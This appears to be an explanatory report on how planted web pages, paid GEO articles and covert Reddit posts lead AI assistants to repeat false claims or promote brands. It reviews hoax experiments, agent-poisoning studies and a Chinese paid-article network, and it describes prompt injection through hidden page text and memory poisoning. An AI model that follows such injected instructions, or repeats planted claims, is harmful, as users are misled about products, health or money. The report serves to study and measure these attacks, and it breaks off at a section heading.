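# How Often AI Assistants Repeat Planted Promotion and False Claims

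## How outside content gets into an AI answer, and what researchers count

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search tool, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, that answers questions in prose, often after searching the web. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, work in much the same way. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews in May, in *I/O 2026*. The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users by October, according to the Alphabet results that Rijo (2026) summarized in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

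AI assistants base many of their answers on web pages, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of influencing those answers. Planted content is text that someone publishes mainly so that AI assistants will repeat it. Businesses plant it to sell things, scammers to defraud people, and propagandists to spread a story. Researchers can measure how often this works, but the figure depends heavily on how assistants assemble an answer and on what the researchers count.

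### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant which home internet provider is the most reliable. The assistant may answer without searching, using only patterns the language model learned from its training text. If it does search, it rarely sends the user's exact words. ChatGPT search typically rewrites the query into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI's help page. Google calls its version "query fan-out". Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described it as splitting a complex query into several parallel ones, fetching results for each and merging them into one answer, the trade publication Search Engine Journal reported.

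Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about US home internet every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They used the companies' developer interfaces and small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Sonar), so the consumer apps may behave differently. They then put the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again and logged the searches. ChatGPT wrote about four keyword-style queries per question, adding the current year to 23% of them and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. Both assistants wrote new queries every time. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%.

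In the next step, retrieval, the assistant fetches web pages and gives their text to the language model before it answers. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 26 pages per question, ordered more by closeness of meaning than by shared keywords. Google's top 50 results for the same queries were missing 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved and 93% of the pages Gemini cited, even though Gemini searches through Google.

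This is slightly at odds with Google's guide for website owners, which says that ordinary search optimization still matters for AI features. Both can be true because a website's standing in search seems to carry over to AI answers better than the rank of any single page. Half of the pages ChatGPT retrieved came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared the domains cited by AI Overviews with those on the first page of ordinary results and found that about 70% appeared in both. Still, a planted page can reach the model without ranking high enough for a person to find it through search.

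The software then places the retrieved text in the model's prompt, alongside the question and some instructions, and the model writes the answer. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) published the prompt for their experimental engine in *GEO*. They give the model five sources and instruct it to use only those and to put a citation directly after every sentence. These instructions are plain-language requests, and nothing forces the model to follow them. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

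A cited page is a web page that an answer lists as a source. Of the 26 pages ChatGPT retrieved, it cited three. All 22,315 links it cited in the replay came from its own search results, so a page had to be retrieved before it could be cited. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of this gap comes from reading order. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

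The other 23 pages don't appear in the source list, though the model had their text while it wrote. This matters particularly for planted promotion, which often takes the form of a listicle, an article that ranks products or companies. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often retrieved lists and comparison pages but seldom cited them. At equal rank, the odds of citation were about half as high for lists and a third as high for comparisons. A researcher who looks only at citations could therefore miss some of these pages' influence.

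### Four ways in

Training data is the slowest route. Developers train a language model on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and text that someone planted there before training can lead the model to associate, say, a brand with the word "reliable". To see what models had absorbed, Chen and Koudas turned search off and asked the models to recommend brands. ChatGPT included a brand in its searches 67% of the time if the brand had come up this way for the same question, and 11% of the time if it had not. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no page it cited named the brand either.

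Chen and Koudas interpret that 46% as the model naming brands from memory. That is probably partly right, since brands that came up without search had 5.8 times the odds of a mention at equal citation support. But the figure covers only cited pages, and an uncited page among the 26 could also have supplied the name. Their controlled experiment is cleaner evidence. They gave the model fixed product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names and told it that the names carried no information. The same description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted those brand associations, but the result suggests how much a planted one might help a brand if it survived into a trained model, which Chen and Koudas did not test.

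Retrieved pages are a much quicker way in, because once a search index picks up a new page, the next answer may draw on it. An industry has grown up around generative engine optimization (GEO), a term that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced for writing or placing web content so that AI assistants cite it or name a brand. GEO can be honest, as when a company rewrites its product page to answer customers' questions, or dishonest, as when it pays for fake reviews. Much of the standard advice may not work. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found no significant gain from question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes or structured data. Pages with a paragraph that closely matched the questions did get more citations, 15.5% more for each standard deviation of better match.

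A planted page is most likely to influence an AI answer in a data void, a question on which the web has so few reliable pages that a single unreliable one can dominate the answer. Chen and Koudas repeated their study on a niche market, proposal software for architecture and construction firms, where the model behind ChatGPT could name the tracked vendors from memory for only 2% to 16% of questions. In that market, a cited third-party page that named a vendor was associated with 39.7 times the odds that ChatGPT's answer named the vendor too. In the home-internet market, which has famous brands, the multiple was 4.2. These are correlations, and the niche market is not quite a data void, but the results fit the expectation that a single page has more influence when there is less other material.

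Prompt injection is text placed in a page, link or document that an AI system may obey as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, someone might hide an instruction to recommend a certain firm in white letters on a white background. This can work because a language model receives its developer's directions, the user's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of words, with no hard barrier between what it should obey and what it should only read. An injected instruction therefore doesn't have to persuade by looking like evidence, as an ordinary planted article does.

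Finally, saved memory lets outside material outlast a single conversation. Some assistants store notes about a user, such as a preference for vegetarian recipes, and add them to the prompt in later chats. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to store a note that a certain company is trustworthy, that note can bias answers weeks later. Most audits would not catch this. Chen and Koudas sent bare questions through developer interfaces, and Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for every search. These are sensible ways to keep one test from affecting the next, but they also remove the user history that saved memory depends on.

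### Mistakes, copied errors and planted claims

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that a mattress maker has won a national safety award that doesn't exist. The model may have made the award up, or garbled a page that mentioned a different prize. It may have accurately copied the claim from a blogger who misread a press release. Or the firm may have paid for an article about the award so that assistants would repeat it.

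The user sees the same sentence in each case, but the remedies have little in common. Making the model stick more closely to its sources would help with invented claims but not with the paid article, because the model is already sticking to that source.

Researchers can check whether an AI invented a claim or copied it by opening the cited page. Xu and colleagues do this at scale by breaking AI Overviews into single factual claims and comparing each one with the text of the pages cited for it. A claim that matches its source may still be false. Telling a blogger's honest error from a paid article is harder, because the difference lies in who published the page and why. A planted page may even include references. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who publishes a false claim on one website and then cites it from another, so the link leads to a real page that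 exists only to support the claim. Experimenters avoid the problem of judging intent by inventing the claim themselves, as one reporter did with an article about hot-dog eating. Outside experiments, researchers have to infer intent from traces such as payment or hidden text.

Coerced promotion is a recommendation that an assistant gives because someone planted content or instructions to produce it. It is also difficult to identify, since a fact-checker cannot mark an opinion such as "This is the best mattress" false. To show that planted material caused a recommendation, researchers need to know what the assistant would have recommended without it. This requires comparing the assistant's answers with those from before the planting, or with its answers to a matched set of questions that the planted content does not affect.

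### Three measures and their margin of error

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 answers about mattresses. Of these, 60 (6%) cite a planted page, 30 (3%) repeat its claim about an award, and 24 (2.4%) repeat the claim without a warning.

The repetition rate is the fraction of answers that state a given false or planted claim as true. Here it is 2.4% under a strict count, or 3% if the count includes the six answers that added a caution. If all 30 repetitions are among the 60 answers that cite the page, it is also correct to say that the assistant repeated the claim in half of the answers that cited it. Headlines tend to use that higher figure, so it helps to check which answers a percentage is based on.

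Source share is the fraction of cited pages that come from a given kind of source. The 6% above is a share of answers, so to convert it to a source share we need to know how many pages the answers cited. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini cited 10.1. If each of the 60 answers contained one planted citation, the source share would be 3% at ChatGPT's rate and about 0.6% at Gemini's. Comparing source shares across assistants is therefore risky, because they can differ even when the number of affected answers is the same.

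The naming rate is the fraction of answers that name a given brand. If 200 of 1,000 answers mention a mattress maker, its naming rate is 20%. We can learn almost nothing about planting from that rate alone, because the firm might be well known or the answers might be warning people against it. If the rate was 17% before the planted page went up, the three-point rise would be more informative.

All of these are estimates from a sample. For a rate p from n independent answers, the approximate 95% margin of error is

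1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n).

With p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.011, so the 3% has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The formula is unreliable for very rare events. If no answer out of 1,000 repeats the claim, it gives a margin of zero, which can't be right, so a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3/n, here 0.3%.

The bigger problem is that the answers may not be independent. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 20 questions, each asked 50 times. Answers to the same question tend to be alike because the same pages keep turning up for it. All 30 answers that repeated planted content might come from a single question, and another set of 20 questions might have included no such question, or three. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1+(m−1)ρ), where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike those answers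 are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 50 and a moderate ρ of 0.3, the margin grows from 1.1 percentage points to 4.2. With a measured rate of 3%, the true rate could then be anywhere from nearly zero to about 7%.

Researchers can generalize better by asking more questions, but repeating the same ones barely helps. Chen and Koudas's home-internet collection contains 143,249 answers, but for conclusions about home-internet questions in general, the relevant sample size is 651 questions.

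### Why the questions decide what a rate means

Even a precise rate applies only to the kind of questions tested. The false award might appear in 3% of answers to general questions about mattresses, but in most answers to questions about whether this particular firm has won any awards. In a random sample of everything people type into the assistant, the rate would be close to zero, because hardly anyone is asking about mattresses. These results are compatible because the narrow question measures how vulnerable the assistant is once the subject comes up, while the random sample measures how often users see the claim.

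The wording of a question matters as well as its subject. A leading question assumes that a false claim is true, as in "why did this firm win the safety award?", and encourages an answer that accepts it. Wording can also affect whether an AI answer appears at all. When Xu and colleagues ran trending searches in spring 2026, they got an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

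Results also depend on when they are measured. Chen and Koudas compared how often assistants cited the same pages in different two-week windows. For pages on the same website, windows ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the variation in citation frequency for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini, although the models had not changed.

Researchers would ideally test AI assistants with questions from real users, but the companies hold those logs, so outsiders use substitutes. Xu and colleagues took their questions from Google's public list of trending searches, which favors topics in the news. Chen and Koudas used questions written for a company that wanted to track its own visibility. Other auditors write questions around false claims they already know are circulating, which helps them find failures but gives a poor estimate of how common those failures are in everyday use.

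## Planted articles and forum posts: experiments with invented claims

Several reporters and researchers have invented a claim, planted it online and checked whether AI assistants repeated it. If the invented details appear in an answer, they almost certainly came from the planted text. These experiments are therefore good evidence that assistants can repeat planted claims, but they don't reliably show how often this happens, because most of them concern a subject that nobody else has written about.

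### The hot-dog champion

The best-known test began with an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked the best of them by their performance in a South Dakota championship that never took place. Germain put himself first. The others were a mix of invented people and real reporters who had given permission, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He described the results of the test for the BBC in February 2026.

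Germain wrote the article in 20 minutes. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim as fact, while Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to take it more seriously.

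Germain also published a ranking of invented traffic police officers by their hula-hooping skill. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed Germain for Scientific American, searched Google for the topic during the recording. The AI Overview described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami who could keep three spinning at once. Her search is a small replication by someone other than Germain, though it used nearly the same words as the planted page.

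Hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists before. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Google's record of search interest in the topic as a flat line. The topic was therefore an almost perfect data void, where an assistant would find one detailed page and nothing to contradict it. An ordinary search engine would have found the same page, but a person who clicked through would have seen that the website belonged to the man ranked first. Germain argues that people rarely check the links under an AI answer.

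Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with an article in which she claimed to have won a later contest, but the assistant she tested kept naming Germain. By then the BBC and several blogs had repeated the original claim to explain that it was false, and Germain thinks this coverage is the main reason the second hoax failed. One failure doesn't prove much, but it is what we would expect if a planted page loses influence as other material appears. The coverage also prevents anyone from repeating the original test cleanly, since a search for the contest now brings up news stories about the hoax.

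Germain did not tell Scientific American how many times he had asked or how many answers repeated the claim, so the test doesn't give a repetition rate. It does show that in February 2026 a claim on a new page of an obscure website could appear in answers from two of the largest AI companies within a day.

Germain ran the test because Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that companies were already doing the same thing in earnest. He found real cases. In one, an assistant's information about a medical product came from a fake study that a company had put online. In others, answers about personal finance drew on sponsored, self-promotional articles. Ticong (2026) reported in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that a BBC follow-up in May found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance.

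These cases matter far more than the hot dogs because a reader who believed the claims could lose money or damage their health. They are also examples that someone found by looking for them, and there is no count of the searches that turned up nothing. Germain cited an unnamed study as finding that when people ask for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself in "something like 44 percent of cases". That is hard to reconcile with Chen and Koudas's finding that ChatGPT seldom cites lists. The question types differ, and requests for "the best" something may bring up many more lists, but without details of the study's design, the 44% figure is best treated as unverified.

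### An invented paperweight maker

A few months earlier, Makosiewicz (2025) ran a more systematic experiment, described in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, built it a website in about an hour, and asked eight AI products the same 56 questions before and after planting false stories about it. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools and benefits if marketers worry about this problem. The article recommends an Ahrefs product for monitoring AI assistants' answers about a brand.

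The products were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Grok wrote the questions, which were designed to contain false premises. They included which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights on X and how the company was handling the backlash over a defective batch.

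In the first round, with only the company's website online, the two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Perplexity got about 40% wrong, often because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Gemini and AI Mode often did not treat the company as real, although Google had indexed its website a couple of weeks earlier. Claude kept answering that the brand did not exist.

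Makosiewicz then planted three conflicting accounts of the company: a glossy blog post, a Reddit question-and-answer session with a supposed insider, and an investigation-style article on Medium, where anyone can publish. At the same time, an official FAQ appeared on the Xarumei website, denying many of the rumors.

In the second round, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted misinformation in 37% to 39% of their answers, while the ChatGPT models stayed below 7%. Gemini had earlier suggested that the brand might be fictional, but now it named a founder and placed the workshop in Portland, Oregon. Both details came from the Medium article. Grok, Copilot and AI Mode also relied on that article. Claude repeated none of the planted claims, but it had not used any of the pages, true or false.

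Since the questions stayed the same, Gemini's reversal is fairly good evidence that the planted pages caused it. Perplexity's result is more ambiguous. It was already getting about 40% of the questions wrong before there was anything to copy, so the planting may have changed the kind of mistake it made more than the number. (The two figures don't count quite the same thing, as the first covers any invented detail and the second only planted ones.)

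The 37% to 39% repetition rate comes from leading questions about a company with no independent coverage, so it should be close to a worst case. A shopper who asked for a good paperweight would probably never have heard of Xarumei.

The experiment's standard for a good answer is also questionable. The ChatGPT models did well largely because they trusted the official website, which they cited in 84% of their answers. But the company did not exist, so the official answers were planted too. Trusting a company's own account helps when outsiders are spreading lies about an honest firm, but it would be harmful in the cases Germain found, where the company itself was the source of the misleading material. By a stricter standard, Claude gave the most accurate answer, though an assistant that ignores small websites would also fail to recognize a real new business.

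Makosiewicz suggests that the Medium article was persuasive because it debunked some of the other rumors before introducing its own. That may be right, but the article also contained unusually specific figures. Because the experiment used only one such article, it can't separate the effect of the debunking from the effects of the figures or the website.

China's annual consumer-rights television broadcast made a similar demonstration in March 2026 with a fictitious product. It had the same limitation as the hot dog and paperweight experiments, because there were no genuine reviews to compete with the planted material.

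### A recommendation inside an existing discussion

Most commercial questions are not data voids. Thousands of people have written about where to eat in Austin, and a planted recommendation would have to compete with everything they wrote. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this harder case in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, which first circulated in May. The product or business in each test was still invented, but the subject was popular and the planted text was a short addition to an existing page.

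Earlier laboratory work had shown that text written to sway a model could do so. In 2024, Pfrommer and colleagues found that manipulated web pages could promote chosen sources in conversational search, and Nestaas and colleagues biased a model's output towards products of their choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that Pfrommer's team assumed an attacker could change the pages in question, and that Nestaas's team did not examine which pages AI systems actually use. Many real attempts would presumably fail because the attacker could not change a page or because the AI system did not use it.

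Deep-research agents are AI systems that split a question into many searches, read the results and write a report with sources. Zhang and colleagues used three open agents from academic groups: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini and searched through Google. The researchers asked them 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. Most of the questions were rewordings of one another, to test whether different phrasings lead to the same pages.

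The agents often retrieved the same pages for different questions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from websites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some of these pages for more than one question. OmniThink found the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. A single comment on one of these pages could therefore affect an agent's answers to many related questions, even if the agent runs dozens of searches.

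The researchers considered it unethical to post the invented claims online, so they used software that sat between the agent and the search engine. The software altered the results only if a chosen page came up. It then added a sentence of about 13 words, recommending an invented business, to the search engine's short extract from that page. In one example, Co-STORM's report on Mexican restaurants near Austin called the nonexistent Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread whose extract the software had altered.

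The results for a single altered page per topic were as follows.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented business | Naming rate when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The fourth column matters most to a user. It is the product of the second and fifth columns, so for Co-STORM it is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51% of generated reports, but this range matches the fifth column, which leaves out runs where the page never came up. Across all runs, the naming rate was between 22% and 37%. No report named an invented business unless the agent had received the altered text.

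Even 22% is a lot for one sentence on one page, but the simulation made the attack easier by always including the planted sentence in the search extract. A real search engine chooses which part of a long thread to show, and it might well leave out a new comment at the bottom.

In a second test, the researchers removed that advantage by giving the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a planted passage of about 130 words at the end. They altered three pages per topic, and the agents named the invented business in 18% to 31% of all reports, compared with 33% to 46% when the three altered pages were short extracts. The longer surrounding text weakened the effect considerably but didn't come close to eliminating it. Part of the drop occurred because the agents received the planted text less often.

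The subject also made a large difference. When an altered page came up, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues guess that the models are more likely to discount claims about unknown currencies. General questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements gave almost nothing to measure, because hardly any user-written page came up repeatedly.

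Results differed for more specific health questions. The researchers took 460 questions from posts in online communities about supplements and peptides (short chains of amino acids that some people inject or take for fitness), choosing substances with little good evidence behind them. They rewrote the posts as questions for Co-STORM and planted a recommendation for a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 runs and named the compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%). This is probably the most useful figure in the study, because the questions came from real people and are much more varied than 11 topics in different wordings. However, it covers only one experimental agent with an older, small model.

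It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial agents, because the researchers could not insert text into those agents' searches and only counted their citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written websites, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4% (three of 748). If OpenAI's agent rarely reads Reddit, a comment there is unlikely to influence it, but the agent could also read such pages without citing them. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Mochizuki and colleagues, which found that outsiders could easily modify 7% to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

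Moderation is the other large unknown. The researchers assumed in their simulation that a planted comment stays up, but a moderator might delete a real one before any search engine indexes it. They did not measure how long such comments stay up.

In tests, software had trouble recognizing the planted text. Three standard detectors look for text that a language model rates as improbable, which works against the garbled strings used in some older attacks. The best detector scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the planted comments were slightly more fluent than the genuine ones. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang said that the text of a comment gives a moderator little to go on, because real people recommend good restaurants too.

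Ignoring user-written websites would stop this kind of planting. When the researchers tried it with Co-STORM, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still describe blocking as harmful to quality, arguing that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes and doesn't measure the loss of first-hand experience. That seems plausible for questions such as whether a clinic's staff are pleasant, but their data don't show it.

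### Paid posts on Reddit

There is good evidence that companies are trying this outside the laboratory. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers had been covertly promoting these products there. The moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO". AEO stands for answer engine optimization, another name for GEO. 404 Media first reported this in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

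The story spread widely, including to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* and an OECD incident record, *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). Both are based on press coverage of the same announcement, so they add little independent confirmation.

One of the moderators later gave 404 Media the example of a thread that asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After the thread attracted comments, its author edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. This is an experienced moderator's suspicion, not proof, but it shows how ordinary a promotional post can look.

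Agencies are more open about their aims. 404 Media reported that the company RedRover advertises brand placements on Reddit as a way to change AI search results. Pixel Envy's *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots* quotes The Verge on "a whole host of startups, brands, and agencies" coming to the platform with the same hope. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that moderators of a community about business software banned promotional posts in June after a flood of marketing campaigns.

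Some of this is honest GEO, which companies do under their own names. The deceptive version depends on accounts that appear to belong to ordinary customers, and it seems cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found votes on sale for two cents each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth would lift a post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. Novaknown is a small outlet, and it calculated this from an advertised price without buying votes to test whether an assistant would pick up the post.

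Reddit says it has fought fake accounts for 20 years and now asks suspicious automated ones to prove that a person is behind them. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reported in July that the company has also started using AI to find covert marketing. Its new tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The vote count gives some idea of how much manipulation people attempt, but many of those votes may have nothing to do with AI assistants, and the count excludes fake votes that remain on the site.

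Outsiders have trouble measuring what remains. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh looked for astroturfing, which is paid promotion disguised as the opinions of ordinary people, in 51,129 comments from six Reddit communities about knives. If a few paid accounts were pushing brands, they should have written an unusually large share of the recommendations. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the share was 31%, compared with an expected 8%.

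The accounts behind this suspicious-looking pattern seem ordinary. On average they were four and a half years old and had been active in 66 communities, just like a comparison group. They might belong to paid promoters with well-maintained accounts or to enthusiasts of one knife brand. Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration but not who paid for it. This is a personal project on one hobby, but it illustrates the general difficulty that successful covert promotion leaves few traces in public data.

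The experiments show that planted text can change AI answers, and both the text and its effects are known, but the products and companies are invented. The Reddit cases involve real products and sellers, but nobody has measured how many AI answers changed. To measure this, a researcher would need to identify a campaign early and record how often assistants named the brand before, during and after it. The ban on r/biohackers might have provided such an opportunity, since it cut off new posts on a known date, but no published measurement appears to have used it.

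### Google's spam rules and later tests

On May 15, 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported that Google had changed the opening paragraph of its spam policies. The policies define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into featuring content prominently. The new wording makes clear that the policies also cover AI-written responses in Google Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. A website that breaks the policies can lose its place in Google's results.

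Google described this as a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, the hot-dog page was already against the rules in February and still appeared in AI Overviews. The new text makes the rules clearer to website owners, but by itself it doesn't improve Google's ability to detect a planted page.

Enforcement may also be harder than it was for ordinary search. Google's traditional remedy is to push a bad page down the rankings, where few people will see it. But most of the pages that Gemini cited in Chen and Koudas's study were not among Google's top results, so a demoted page might still be available to AI answers unless Google removes it from those too. According to Ticong, Ray told the BBC that a search engine used to offer ten links to compare, while "AI just gives you one answer". A planted page that reaches the answer therefore has less competition for the reader's attention.

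Planting still worked in later tests, though not reliably. In October, Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers had posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. These failures are useful evidence because failed hoaxes rarely make the news, and looking only at successful ones would make planting seem easier than it is.

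A political hoax from the summer shows that a data void can exist even around someone as heavily covered as Donald Trump. Members of a Reddit community invented a story that JD Vance had bitten Trump and given him rabies. They supported it with fake posts, screenshots and a fake website, and AI search tools accepted it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, a Russian-language report from June. DuckDuckGo's AI summary at one point said that Trump had died of the disease, as AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported. There are many reliable pages about Trump, but before the hoax no news organization had any reason to publish one saying that he did not have rabies, so the planted pages were nearly the only ones on the subject.

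## A network of paid articles in China and the nine assistants that cite it

In China, a company can pay an agency to get AI assistants to recommend it. The agency writes promotional articles that look like ordinary reviews or news and publishes them through accounts on websites that assistants search. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such operation from its accounts to the AI answers that cite its articles. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Georgia Tech published the study in November. Unlike the hot-dog and paperweight tests, it mostly concerns real companies with something to sell.

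Wang Dingtao, an official at a Beijing industry association, described the trade in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). The client chooses which assistants it wants to appear in. The agency, known as a GEO vendor, works out what buyers ask, writes articles around those questions and decides where to publish them. Many customers are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Sellers of health products, appliances and cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and their industries have loose standards.

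### From two purchased articles to 3,755 accounts

Nobody publishes a list of the accounts that carry these articles. To get a reliable starting point, Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and on 360kuai, a news feed run by the search company Qihoo 360. They are the only articles in the study that the researchers know are paid promotion, or "placements".

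A search tool called GEOHunter started from the two accounts that published them. It collects everything an account has published, and a language model proposes the names of likely clients from the titles. A further check drops names that are too general or too famous, because ordinary people write about those too. GEOHunter then searches the platforms for each remaining name, lists every account that has used it in a title, and checks whether each account belongs to the network. It repeats the process with the accounts it accepts to find more client names. The researchers also used client names from Bilibili to start a search on Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

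To be accepted, an account had to have published something since the start of 2025 and show at least one of three signs of coordination:

- It had promoted at least two of the clients.
- It had used the same title as another account for the same client, or a very similar one.
- It had posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so.

The idea is that few people write about an obscure brand of liver pills, and three unrelated people would rarely do so on the same day.

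By 23 October 2026, GEOHunter had accepted 3,755 accounts, including 2,397 on Bilibili. The researchers collected the articles of 2,016 accounts and set aside 31 that were genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published about 733,000 articles since 2019, and the researchers classified 466,357 of them as placements.

### How reliable the counts are

To test the membership rule, an annotator read the article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the three signs, and reached a firm verdict on 72. The annotator assigned 65 of these to the network, and the rule accepted 60 of the 65 (92%). The rule also accepted five of the seven accounts that the annotator judged ordinary, so the annotator had placed 60 of the 65 accounts it accepted (also 92%) in the network.

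The second figure is less impressive than it looks because almost every account in the sample belonged to the network. A rule that assigned all 72 accounts to the network would have been right 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven ordinary accounts are too few to show how well the rule excludes such accounts. The first sign is probably the weakest, since an enthusiast who reviewed products from two of the clients would also show it.

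The count of 466,357 placements is also rough, and "several hundred thousand" is a safer description. Only 11% name an identified client in the title. Software labeled the rest using the wording of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 Bilibili articles, but the study's kappa score of 0.52, a measure of agreement beyond chance, implies that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement. The classifier labeled about 160,000 of the placements, and for a third of those it put the probability below 60%.

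GEOHunter probably also missed some accounts. Tang and colleagues estimated how many using a method from ecology, which infers the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. By this estimate, GEOHunter found 66% of the Bilibili accounts that name searches could reach, 74% of those on Baijiahao and 90% of those on 360kuai.

The evidence that accounts coordinate is stronger than the evidence about any single account. For each client, the researchers measured how often an account's active weeks coincided with another account's posts about the same client. They then shifted each account's posting dates at random, which preserved its level of activity but broke any link in timing with other accounts. For the median client on Bilibili, the overlap was 61.5% in the real data and 29.4% in the shifted data. The real overlap was still higher when they left out accounts that had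 qualified only because of same-day posting, since counting those would have made the argument circular.

One Baijiahao account, with a name similar to that of the Bilibili seed account, published 17 articles during the study period. Sixteen of the titles also appeared on the seed account, typically half a minute apart. This timing is hard to explain without a common publisher or shared software. It doesn't prove that one company runs all 3,755 accounts, because several vendors could be using the same pool.

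### What the network publishes

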